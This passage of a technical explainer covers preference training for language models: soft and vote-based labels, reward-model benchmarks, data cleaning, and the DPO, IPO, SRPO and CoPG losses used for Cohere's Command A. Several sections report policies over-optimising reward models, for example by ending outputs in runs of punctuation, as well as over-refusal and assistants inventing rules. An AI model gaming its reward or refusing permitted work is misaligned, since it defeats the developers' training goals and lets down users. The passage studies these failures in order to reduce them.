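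This works well for matters of taste. If a third of employees would prefer a warmer greeting, 0.667 is the right label for the plainer one. In the HR pair, where the vote for B is a mistake, a developer who has checked the policy has good reason to use 0.999 instead.

Vote shares from small groups are also crude. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) turned the votes in MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, into labels of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A unanimous vote gives a label of 1, and therefore an unlimited gap, even if only a few people voted.

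### Counting votes with VPO

A share also takes no account of how many people voted. A result of 2 to 1 gives the same label as 200 to 100, although the second is much stronger evidence. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, proposed a label that depends on both the share and the number of votes:

$$p=\frac{v_1+c}{v_1+v_2+2c},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for each completion. The constant $c$ acts like a number of imaginary votes for each side, and the researchers set it to 1. The HR vote then gives 3/5, or 0.6, while 200 to 100 still gives 0.67. A unanimous vote of three gives 0.8.

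The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. When $c$ is 1, the method treats every possible value of $p$ as equally likely before anyone votes. The votes make some values more likely than others, and the label is the average of the resulting distribution.

Cho and colleagues illustrate the method with a Reddit discussion about sugar in cheesecake, where four comments had 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. Ordinary labels treat 15 against 14 the same as 101 against 9, while VPO sets targets of 0.52 and 0.91. Reddit votes are a rough substitute for comparisons because readers vote on each comment separately and may never see both comments in a pair.

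The researchers also converted scores from a model judge into votes by raising 2 to the power of the score. If a judge gave completion A a 9 and B a 6, the scores would count as 512 and 64 votes, and the label would be 0.89. Scores of 9 and 8 would give 0.67. The choice of 2 is fairly arbitrary, but it determines how much a one-point difference affects the label.

They then used these labels in DPO, whose loss has the same form but computes the rewards from the policy's own probabilities. The table shows how often, on 805 general prompts, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training. The last two columns correct for length.

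| Model and training data | DPO | DPO with VPO labels | DPO, length-corrected | VPO labels, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit | 55.9% | 57.1% | 55.9% | 56.7% |
| LLaMA 7B, Reddit | 32.7% | 55.4% | 24.2% | 49.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, UltraFeedback | 53.9% | 56.9% | 58.1% | 56.6% |

VPO's gains over DPO were small for Pythia, and DPO did better in one of the length-corrected comparisons. The gain for LLaMA was large mostly because ordinary DPO had made the model much worse and VPO did not. The reward gap kept growing during training with hard labels, as the formula predicts, but levelled off with VPO's labels.

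A simpler remedy is to give every winner a label of 0.7, regardless of the votes. This raised LLaMA's uncorrected win rate to 52.1%, close to VPO's result, but lowered Pythia's to 49.6%. The main advantage of vote counts may be that the developer doesn't have to guess one noise level for the whole dataset. LLaMA and Pythia were already old by 2024, so it is uncertain how much current models would benefit. In the journal version, Cho, Park and Lee (2026) report that VPO also works for training reward models.

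### Command A's reward model

For Command A, Cohere trained a Bradley-Terry reward model with soft labels and used it for reinforcement learning, evaluation and data filtering. The first stage of training used about 4 million relabelled pairs. The second used about 350,000 higher-quality pairs, with a batch size of 16 instead of 1,024 and a peak learning rate about a thirteenth as high, so it could refine what the model had learned in the first without overwriting much of it.

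Labels in the second stage came from three sources. Some reflected how strongly people preferred one completion, although Cohere doesn't publish the numbers it used for "slightly better" or "much better". Others came from ensembles of models. Gold-standard pairs, whose labels Cohere trusted most, got a fixed label of 0.999, or 0.5 for ties. A label of 0.999 means the winner is almost certainly better, but it still limits the ideal gap to 6.9.

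Moving pairs to the first stage when an ensemble contradicted people carried a risk. Suppose people correctly chose A in the HR pair and the ensemble chose B because of its friendly tone. The pair would probably enter the first stage with B marked as better, and the reward model would learn to prefer the worse response. Later pairs with correct labels could correct this.

Cohere trained its reward models on each dataset only once because they tended to memorise the data, and their performance collapsed on a second pass. This doesn't happen to every reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the best reward model trained for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data, and eight of these were trained on the data twice. The reason for the difference is unclear.

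Cohere notes that its loss resembles one from Apple's 2024 model report. Apple's later report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes combining a preference loss with grades for individual answers. The Bradley-Terry model learns only the differences between rewards, so two terrible answers can get the same rewards as two excellent ones. Grading each answer could help with this.

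In 2025, Command A's reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench and an average of 72.3% on RMB. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model gives the better completion the higher reward. RMB has 25,845 test cases from 49 practical scenarios, according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). In some of them, the reward model has to pick the best of several completions.

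### How developers test reward models

A high RewardBench score has become weak evidence of quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results when developers used them to train a language model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, similarly found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench didn't reliably improve scores on newer tests. Their results, with Command A's added, show how much the ranking depends on the test:

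| Reward model or judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A's reward model | 92.7 | – | 72.3 | – |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.8 | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 92.8 |

Command A's reward model was competitive in early 2025, although Cohere may have averaged its RMB score differently. By July, the small Skywork model scored far higher on RMB.

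*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used five newer benchmarks: RewardBench 2, RMB, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and PPE. PPE tests agreement with both human preferences and known correct answers. Researchers still use the original RewardBench, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* did in November 2026.

Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder by giving the reward model one correct completion and three wrong ones for most prompts, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. About 70% of the prompts were unpublished requests from real users. Leading models scored around 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and did especially badly on exact instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". This should worry an enterprise developer, because a reward model that gives high scores to responses that break such instructions would do the same when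 the HR assistant exceeds its two-sentence limit.

In RM-Bench's hard cases, the worse answer has the more attractive formatting. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B was right in 92.1% of easy cases but only 54.0% of hard ones, barely better than chance. A reward model like that could easily give B the higher score in the HR pair. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model was right in 97.0% of easy cases and 86.5% of hard ones.

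General tests don't cover most specialised enterprise work, but some newer tests cover law. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests preferences between legal answers and shows each pair to model judges in both orders. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains and tests reward models on whether legal answers are supported by their sources and whether the answering model declines when it should. One model labelled the paper's 2,400 answers, and three others then relabelled them. The preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in 1.2%. The labels therefore didn't depend much on which model assigned them, but all four models could still share the same mistakes.

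Even a good test can't fully predict how useful a reward model will be. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 completions, and the quality of the models' choices had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. When the researchers used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models if they came from the same model family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. Without that match, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. Cohere built its internal reward models from recent Command A checkpoints, so it probably avoided a mismatch in model family. Matching doesn't prevent over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

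### Cleaning noisy labels

Instead of softening doubtful labels, a developer can remove the pairs or reverse the labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods for doing this:

| How the method finds doubtful pairs | What it does with them | Number of methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores the dispreferred completion higher | Removes or flips | 2 |
| Reward models trained on the same dataset give the pair one of the smallest gaps | Removes or flips | 2 |
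| All six public reward models disagree with the label | Removes or flips | 2 |
| More than half of the six disagree | Removes or flips | 2 |
| The prompt is simple, or resembles prompts already chosen | Removes | 2 |
| The prompt makes the preferred completion too easy to predict, or doesn't help to predict it | Removes | 1 |
| The two completions differ little on that measure of predictability | Removes or flips | 2 |

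They applied each method to four datasets and trained Llama-3-8B on the results, first by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred completions and then by DPO. A separate reward model scored the trained models' answers. These are the average scores for two of the approaches:

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
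| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest score on all four datasets. Five of the approaches had one version that removed pairs and another that flipped them, giving 20 comparisons across the datasets. Removal beat flipping in 16 of these. Removal also beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20, while flipping did so in three.

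To find out why flipping did so badly, Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs in HelpSteer2 that the majority vote had marked as unreliable. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both completions were often generic or invented, so reversing the label couldn't help. Some of the original labels were correct, so flipping made them wrong.

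Majority voting may look better than it is, because reward models chose the pairs and another reward model graded the result. When GPT-4o compared answers instead, removal by majority vote was best on only one dataset. Yeh and Li point out that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so they couldn't measure how many good pairs each method removed. In the HR example, four reward models that liked B's friendly tone would be enough to remove a correctly labelled pair. If the developer flipped the label instead, the assistant would learn to invent approval rules.

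Flipping worked better for Liu, Zeng and colleagues. They trained their main reward models on 26 million of 40 million public pairs, then trained an experimental version that also used flipped pairs from the discarded 14 million. The average score over seven tests rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Their flips drew on human judgments, which guided the models that labelled most of the data. They were also training a reward model, which can learn something useful from two bad completions if the label correctly identifies the less bad one, whereas Yeh and Li's language model was learning to write such completions.

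In an early experiment for the Skywork project, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that cleaning the preference data with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human cleaning raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two completions added 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for annotators who also had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools. Developers may gain more from giving a few annotators the means to check facts than from adding another automatic filter.

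### What is lost when disputed items are dropped

Wang, He and colleagues found that annotators chose opposite sides on 45.64% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset when they judged overall quality. The annotators agreed completely on harmlessness in 87.11% of cases. A developer who dropped every pair with opposing votes would lose nearly half the data and be left with too many easy choices and too few about style or helpfulness.

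Dropping pairs that judges disagree on can still help when data is plentiful. Yin and Shi concluded that training on preferences shared by several judges uses data more efficiently. Yeh and Li's results also suggest that many disputed pairs are bad data.

However, annotators also disagree about pairs that are useful for training. The HR vote was split because one annotator missed a plausible but invented rule. Inventing such rules is the kind of error the assistant most needs to avoid, and dropping pairs like this would leave only errors that everyone notices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes removing pairs whose preference is verifiably wrong and keeping those where annotators agree on the winner but not on how good each answer is. That is sensible, but in cases like the HR pair annotators disagree on the winner, so someone has to check the policy.

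Some direct evidence for keeping disagreement in the labels comes from a different task. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes training models to find political arguments with unstated parts. Annotators disagreed most about implicit cases. A model trained on majority votes found 60.8% of these, while one trained on soft labels from the same data found 70.6%. The two models also had different training objectives, so the gain may not come entirely from the labels.

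Dropping ties also leaves the reward model with no examples of equally good answers, so it may learn to score one above another arbitrarily. RewardBench 2 tests for this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above a wrong answer. If it scores "red" much higher than "green", reinforcement learning will make the policy's answers less varied without making them better.

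Soft labels lose information too. A label of 0.5 could mean that annotators have no preference, or that half strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B. Wang, He and colleagues addressed this with a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. The range shows how uncertain the model is, so a developer can send the doubtful cases to people. When the researchers set aside the 30% of RMB's helpfulness pairs with the most uncertain scores, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% on the remaining pairs.

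## How the model is trained on preferences

The two-to-one vote on the HR pair affects the assistant only once the developer uses it to adjust the model's parameters. The adjustment should make answers like A more likely and answers like B less likely, without making the assistant worse at what it already does well. Developers have many algorithms for this, and most start from the same goal.

### The goal and its solution

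The goal is a high reward for a model that stays close to where it started:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to completion $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, and $R$ is the reward. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over completions sampled from the policy. The log ratio is positive for a completion that training has made more likely. Its average over the policy's own completions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities become more different. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

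Without that penalty, the best policy would answer every prompt with its highest-scoring completion. If the reward model overrated friendly answers that contain invented rules, the assistant would write only answers of that kind.

The best policy has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(R(x,y)/\beta\bigr)}{Z(x)}.$$

It multiplies each completion's original probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for $R$ and put the result into the goal. For a single prompt, the goal becomes

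$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Training can't change the first term. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose a reward model scores HR completion A at 1.7 and B at −0.5, a gap of 2.2. With $\beta=1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{2.2}$, or about 9. With $\beta=0.1$, it multiplies them by $e^{22}$, or about 3.6 billion, though real training never gets that far.

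Nobody can compute the best policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible completion. The algorithms below are different ways around this problem.

### From the goal to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, avoids $Z(x)$ by comparing two completions of the same prompt. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of the derivation, which has three steps.

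First, take the logarithm of the formula for the best policy and solve for the reward:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

If a policy is best for some reward, its probabilities therefore determine that reward, except for an unknown amount that depends only on the prompt.

Next, subtract B's reward from A's. Both completions answer the same prompt, so the unknown amount cancels:

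$$R_A-R_B=\beta g,\qquad g=\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

The gap $g$ measures how much training has raised A's log-probability compared with B's.

Finally, put this reward gap into the Bradley-Terry loss, which reward models also use. For a pair in which A is the winner, the result is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta g).$$

The developer can train the language model on labelled pairs as if it were a reward model. The only inputs to this training are the probabilities that the language model (the policy) and the reference model give to the two stored completions in each pair.

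DPO made preference training possible for many more groups. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that many people were struggling to build open versions of the older method when the DPO paper appeared, and that most "aligned" open models had received only supervised fine-tuning. It took until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that worked.

### One update on the HR pair

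A completion's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it is a large negative number even for a natural answer. Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −44 to A and −61 to B. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so $g$ is initially zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. The table shows two possible results of training with $\beta=0.1$.

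| | Log-probability of A | Log-probability of B | Gap $g$ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −44 | −61 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both become more likely | −42 | −60 | 1 | 0.644 |
| Both become less likely | −46 | −71 | 8 | 0.371 |

In the middle row, A gains 2 and B gains 1, so the gap is 1 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1)=0.644$. In the last row, A loses 2 and B loses 10, so the gap is 8 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.8)=0.371$. The DPO loss depends only on the gap, so it is much lower in the last row even though the assistant has become less likely to give the correct answer.

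The direction of each update comes from the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(A)-\nabla\log\pi(B)\bigr].$$

Moving against this gradient pushes A up and B down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta g)$ sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.31 when the gap is 8, and it never reaches zero.

### When the preferred completion becomes less likely

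Researchers call the result in the last row likelihood displacement. A's probability has fallen to $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of its original value, and B's has fallen by a factor of about 22,000. The probabilities of all completions still add up to 1, so other completions must have gained what A and B lost. Nobody labelled those completions. One might be a better-worded version of A, and another might contain a different, made-up rule.

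A can become less likely even though the gradient pushes its probability up. The same parameters produce both completions, and A and B share a lot of wording, such as "up to five" and "by 31 March". An update that makes B much less likely can also make this shared wording less likely. If that effect is larger than the upward push on A, both completions become less likely.

The effect can be much stronger than in the example. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* describes how DPO overfits the preference labels, which pushes its implied rewards towards infinity and sometimes drives even the preferred completions' probabilities to zero. This fits the earlier point that a hard label sets no limit on the gap.

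A modest fall in A's probability isn't always harmful. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that raising the probabilities of better completions, and widening their margins over worse ones, didn't necessarily improve performance and could reduce it. High probabilities went with better recall of facts, while slightly lower ones tended to make outputs more varied and help with unfamiliar prompts. I would expect an HR assistant to need recall of the supplied policy more than variety, but a drop in A's probability doesn't always mean that training has failed.

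#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the preferred completion, which pushes its probability up whatever happens to the other one. This term must have enough weight, however. Suppose A has 30 tokens and the SFT loss is averaged per token. The SFT loss is 1.40 if A's log-probability rises to −42 and 1.53 if it falls to −46. Adding this to the DPO loss with equal weight gives totals of 2.04 and 1.90, so the result in which both completions fall still has the lower loss. The SFT term would need slightly more than twice that weight to reverse the order.

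Another remedy gives each completion its own target. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) sets out the losses of several methods side by side. One of them, Cal-DPO, adds two squared penalties to a DPO-style loss:

$$\left(r_A-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\left(r_B+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the changes in the two log-probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, A should rise by 5 and B should fall by 5. The total loss for the HR pair starts at 50.7. It drops to 45.3 if both completions become slightly more likely, but rises to 74.0 if A loses 2 and B loses 10. Cal-DPO therefore penalises the displacement that DPO rewards.

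At least one released family of models, Liquid AI's LFM2, uses this kind of mixture. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a loss with a relative part, which compares the two completions, and an absolute part with a weight of 0.2. The absolute part comes from the method that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used to get good results from their minimally revised pairs.

The distillation paper's remedy is to train the policy so that its implied rewards match those of a separate reward model. This gives the gap between the two completions' implied rewards a finite target, but the probabilities of both completions can still fall together.

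### IPO's fixed gap

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also gives the gap a finite target, without a reward model. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\left(g-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the target is 5. The HR pair starts with a loss of 25. At a gap of 1 the loss is 16, and at a gap of 8 it is 9. A gap of 8 is above the target, so the next update would narrow it, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

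IPO also treats split votes differently from DPO. If the developer puts all three annotators' votes on the HR pair into the dataset, two set a target of 5 and the third sets a target of −5. IPO's squared loss is lowest at their average, 1.7. With the same votes, DPO's loss is lowest at $\log 2/0.1$, or 6.9. If the vote is unanimous, IPO's target is still 5, but DPO has no limit. IPO is therefore less likely to overfit when a handful of annotators happen to agree.

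It doesn't prevent displacement, though. If A loses 2 and B loses 7, the gap is exactly 5 and the IPO loss is zero.

The choice between such losses may matter less than the number of competing methods suggests. Earlier comparisons often used a different training recipe for each method, which made it hard to tell what caused an improvement. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* put popular methods through the same training stages, gave them all the same adjustable setting, and tested them on instruction-following and mathematics. The exact score that each method computes for a completion was not the main difference between them.

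### SRPO, or learning to revise

Cohere's own method, Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimisation (SRPO), uses preference pairs to teach a model how to improve an answer. Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* that the pairs are better suited to this than to teaching the model the best answer, which probably isn't in the dataset.

SRPO trains a writer, $\pi$, and a reviser, $\pi_\dagger$. The writer produces a completion $y_1$, and the reviser sees it and produces a new version $y_2$. The objective is

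$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi_\dagger}\;\mathbb{E}\left[P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\dagger\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

$P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)$ is the probability that people prefer the revision. Training maximizes this probability for the reviser and minimizes it for the writer, so the writer learns to produce answers that even a good reviser can hardly improve. The two KL terms keep both near the reference model. The reviser has little to fix in A, but if the writer produces B, the reviser can delete the approval rule and cite section 4.2, and most people would prefer the result.

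Two models with opposing goals are difficult to train. Choi and colleagues proved that stored preference pairs and a squared loss are enough to find the solution. The main part of the loss is

$$\bigl[\beta(g+g_\dagger)-1\bigr]^2.$$

Here $g$ is the usual gap, and $g_\dagger$ measures how much training has raised the chance of revising B into A, relative to that of revising A into B. With $\beta=0.1$, the two gaps should add up to 10. Another part of the loss trains the reviser to replace B with A and to leave A unchanged. A single language model writes the drafts and revises them, with the draft included in the prompt for revision.

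#### Dependence on who wrote the completions

The "robust" in SRPO's name refers to a weakness of DPO and IPO: their results can depend on how often each kind of completion appears in the data. Choi and colleagues give an example with three completions, here called C, D and E. People prefer E to C 70% of the time, E to D 75% of the time, and C to D 99% of the time. E is the best because people prefer it to both others.

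IPO rates each completion by its average chance of beating a completion from the dataset. If completions C, D and E are equally common, E averages 65% and C averages 60%, counting a comparison with itself as 50%. If D makes up 70% of the data and the other two 15% each, C's average rises to 81% and E's to 71%. IPO then favours C, although people prefer E when they compare the two directly. In the experiment, DPO also wrongly favoured C when D was more common, while SRPO favoured E in both cases.

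The preferences in this example don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. If C beats D 99% of the time and E beats C 70% of the time, the model implies that E beats D 99.6% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. DPO can't fit all the pairs at once, so it has to compromise, and the most common pairs count most. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives this loss for general sampling and shows that it has exactly one solution, though usually no explicit formula for it. An enterprise developer could easily have this problem. If most of the stored HR answers invent rules, an answer that beats those by a wide margin can rank above one that people like better.

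#### Results with SRPO

Choi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and then had it summarise news articles. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with human-written ones. After five rounds of revision, SRPO's summaries won 90% of the time, 15 percentage points more than DPO's. The gap between the methods was smaller on Reddit posts, where the test resembled the training data. On the Arena-Hard chat test, SRPO led DPO and IPO by 4 points without revision and by 6 points after one revision.

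Some of the headline advantage comes from the extra rounds of revision, which use more computation each time the model answers. The DPO and IPO models were not trained to revise, so it isn't surprising that they failed to improve their drafts. The 4-point lead without revision is the fairer guide for a company that wants an answer in a single pass.

### Correcting for length

In their basic forms, DPO, IPO and SRPO add up log-probabilities over all the tokens of a completion, so the total can change more for a long completion than for a short one. If A has 30 tokens and B has 75, an update that raises every token's log-probability by 0.05 raises A's total by 1.5 and B's by 3.75, so the gap $g$ is −2.25. Dividing each completion's change by its number of tokens gives 0.05 for both and a gap of zero.

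*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes how DPO's implied reward tends to grow with response length, so the method often favours needlessly long, lower-quality responses. Length-normalised DPO, which uses log-probabilities averaged per token, produces more concise responses and trains more stably.

The evidence from Grinsztajn and colleagues is more mixed. They trained Llama 2 7B on the Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and an averaged version of each. The averaged versions earned higher rewards for summaries of a given length. They also needed a $\beta$ 30 times as large, which makes sense because dividing by length shrinks the gap. But when training ran for two passes over the data, all four methods began to exploit the reward model. Some summaries ended in an endless run of question marks and exclamation marks, and the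 averaged versions did this more often. Averaging seems worth using, provided that the developer reads some outputs and stops training in time.

### Contrastive policy gradient

A preference pair records only which completion won, so information is lost when the developer has a score for each one. If one program passes all its tests, the pair is labelled the same way whether the other passes 20% or 95% of them. In *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), who also worked at Cohere, introduced CoPG, an algorithm that uses the scores themselves.

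For two completions, the loss in Command A's report is

$$L_{\text{CoPG}}=\bigl[(R_A-R_B)-\beta g\bigr]^2.$$

The loss is zero when the gap in log-probabilities, $g$, multiplied by $\beta$ equals the gap in rewards. With the HR scores of 1.7 and −0.5 and $\beta=0.1$, that happens at $g=22$. The loss is 4.84 at the start, 4.41 at a gap of 1 and 1.96 at a gap of 8. Past 22 it rises again, and updates reduce the gap. If two completions have equal rewards, the loss is zero only if training has favoured neither, so ties are useful data here.

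This condition appeared in the derivation of DPO, where the best policy satisfies $R_A-R_B=\beta g$ for every pair. CoPG enforces it directly. Flet-Berliac and colleagues proved that only the best policy minimises the average loss, provided that every completion the reference model could write has some chance of appearing in the data. No real dataset meets that requirement, so CoPG can also lower A's probability while widening the gap.

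The algorithm includes IPO as a special case. If the developer gives every winner a reward of ¼ and every loser −¼, the reward gap is ½ and the target for $g$ is $1/(2\beta)$, the same as IPO's. The developer can therefore use one algorithm to train on both test results and preference pairs.

CoPG doesn't require the probability that the original author would write a given completion. Some older methods for learning from stored data do require this probability, which doesn't exist for human-written completions.

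In a small test, Flet-Berliac and colleagues used three options with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, and filled the dataset mostly with the worst one. The correct policy chooses them about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% of the time. CoPG learned this policy, but IPO learned a different one. The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B on the Reddit summaries, using a reward model to provide both the scores for CoPG and the labels for DPO and IPO. CoPG reached the highest reward and DPO the lowest. Because the same reward model graded the results, they are good evidence that CoPG is better at raising a given score, but weaker evidence that people would like its summaries more.

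Monitoring training by the loss alone can miss a collapse in output quality. In this experiment, the quality of new summaries collapsed when $\beta$ was too low, but the loss on held-out pairs did not reflect it. The researchers noticed only because they kept generating and scoring summaries.

### Stored pairs and fresh samples

Offline training uses a fixed dataset. In online training, the policy generates new completions as it learns, and a reward model or a program scores each one. DPO, IPO and SRPO usually work offline, while the older reinforcement learning methods, such as the one used to train InstructGPT, need new completions. CoPG can train offline or online. With two new completions per prompt, it makes the same update as Reinforce Leave-One-Out, an established online method that judges each completion by its reward minus the other's.

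In theory, DPO and online reinforcement learning have the same best policy if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but a stored dataset covers a tiny share of what the model might write. Suppose offline training on the HR pair moves probability to an answer that says employees must apply through the payroll system. The dataset doesn't contain this answer, so no example directly lowers its probability. In online training, the policy would soon write it, and a competent reward model would give it a low score. Online training therefore limits displacement, but only for errors that the reward model can detect.

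Direct comparisons favour fresh data. Flet-Berliac and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Tang and colleagues and by Tajwar and colleagues, that found benefits from fresh samples even for methods like DPO. *BPO* (2024) notes that offline methods keep a fixed reference model, and proposes that online training instead keep the policy close to the model that generated the latest samples. The main comparisons are now old, so these papers are not a reliable guide to the size of the advantage in current models.

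Current practice is consistent with this. In the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, the student model trains on its own completions, with the specialist models as teachers. But developers choose these recipes for many reasons, mainly for reasoning and agent tasks, so their popularity doesn't establish which method is better for tone or faithfulness.

Fresh samples also take a long time to generate. Lambert shows figures from a million attempts in one day of training at Microsoft AI. The median attempt took 2 minutes for following instructions, 12 minutes for using tools and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model went through 249 turns. An offline method generates each completion once and can reuse it in every later experiment. For the HR assistant, whose answers are two sentences long, fresh samples would take very little time.

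The other risk of online training is over-optimisation of the reward model. Offline training can cause it too, as the runs of punctuation show, but an online policy can keep generating new kinds of output, and training reinforces any that exploit flaws in the reward model.

### Command A's choice of losses

Cohere used DPO, IPO, SRPO and CoPG for different parts of Command A's training:

| Part of training | Loss | What Cohere added |
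|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | SRPO | – |
| Agents and tool use | CoPG, offline | – |
| Code | CoPG, offline, $\beta=0.06$ | SFT loss on high-quality code |
| Mathematics and reasoning | CoPG | – |
| Multilingual | DPO, $\beta=0.2$ | SFT loss on the earlier training mixture |
| Safety | IPO, $\beta=0.03$ | SFT loss with equal weight |
| Polishing, offline | SRPO | Averaged log-probabilities |
| Polishing, online | CoPG, two completions per prompt | SFT loss and a penalty for leaving the reference policy |

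For the Instruct model, Cohere tried DPO, IPO, SRPO and an older method called SLiC, whose loss stops falling once the gap reaches a fixed margin. SRPO did best across Cohere's evaluations. Cohere doesn't explain why it used DPO for the multilingual expert. The methods probably varied partly because separate teams tuned separate experts, and perhaps also because no single loss was clearly best everywhere.

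Code suited CoPG because tests give scores. A program that passed every test got a reward of 1, one that passed a fifth got 0.2, and an answer without any valid code got −1. With $\beta=0.06$, the target gap is 13 between the first two and 33 between the first and last.

Cohere found that this training could be unstable. To guard against this, it started from a merged model instead of an individual expert, mixed in ordinary supervised training steps, and finally merged the result with the starting model.

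#### The added SFT loss for safety

Cohere split the safety expert's data into two parts. Pairs that favour a helpful answer went into the IPO loss, examples of safe behaviour went into an SFT loss, and the two losses were weighted equally. Cohere had found that offline preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal but less efficient than SFT at making the model safer.

The mathematics of the losses may explain this. Training on a pair that prefers a refusal to a harmful answer only requires the refusal to become more likely relative to that answer. Both could become less likely while a differently worded harmful answer becomes more likely. An SFT loss raises the probability of the refusal itself. Comparisons are more useful for reducing over-refusal, because the model needs to learn that answering a specific request is better than refusing it.

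IPO and DPO performed about equally well on safety, and SLiC gave a worse balance between refusing too much and too little. Cohere also cut the peak learning rate to a hundredth of its value in the SFT stage. Li and colleagues cut it to a tenth for their chat model and went through their set of about 100,000 pairs only once. A low learning rate and few passes are a simple way to guard against overfitting, which Cohere found was a greater risk for its larger model.

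#### Alternating offline and online training

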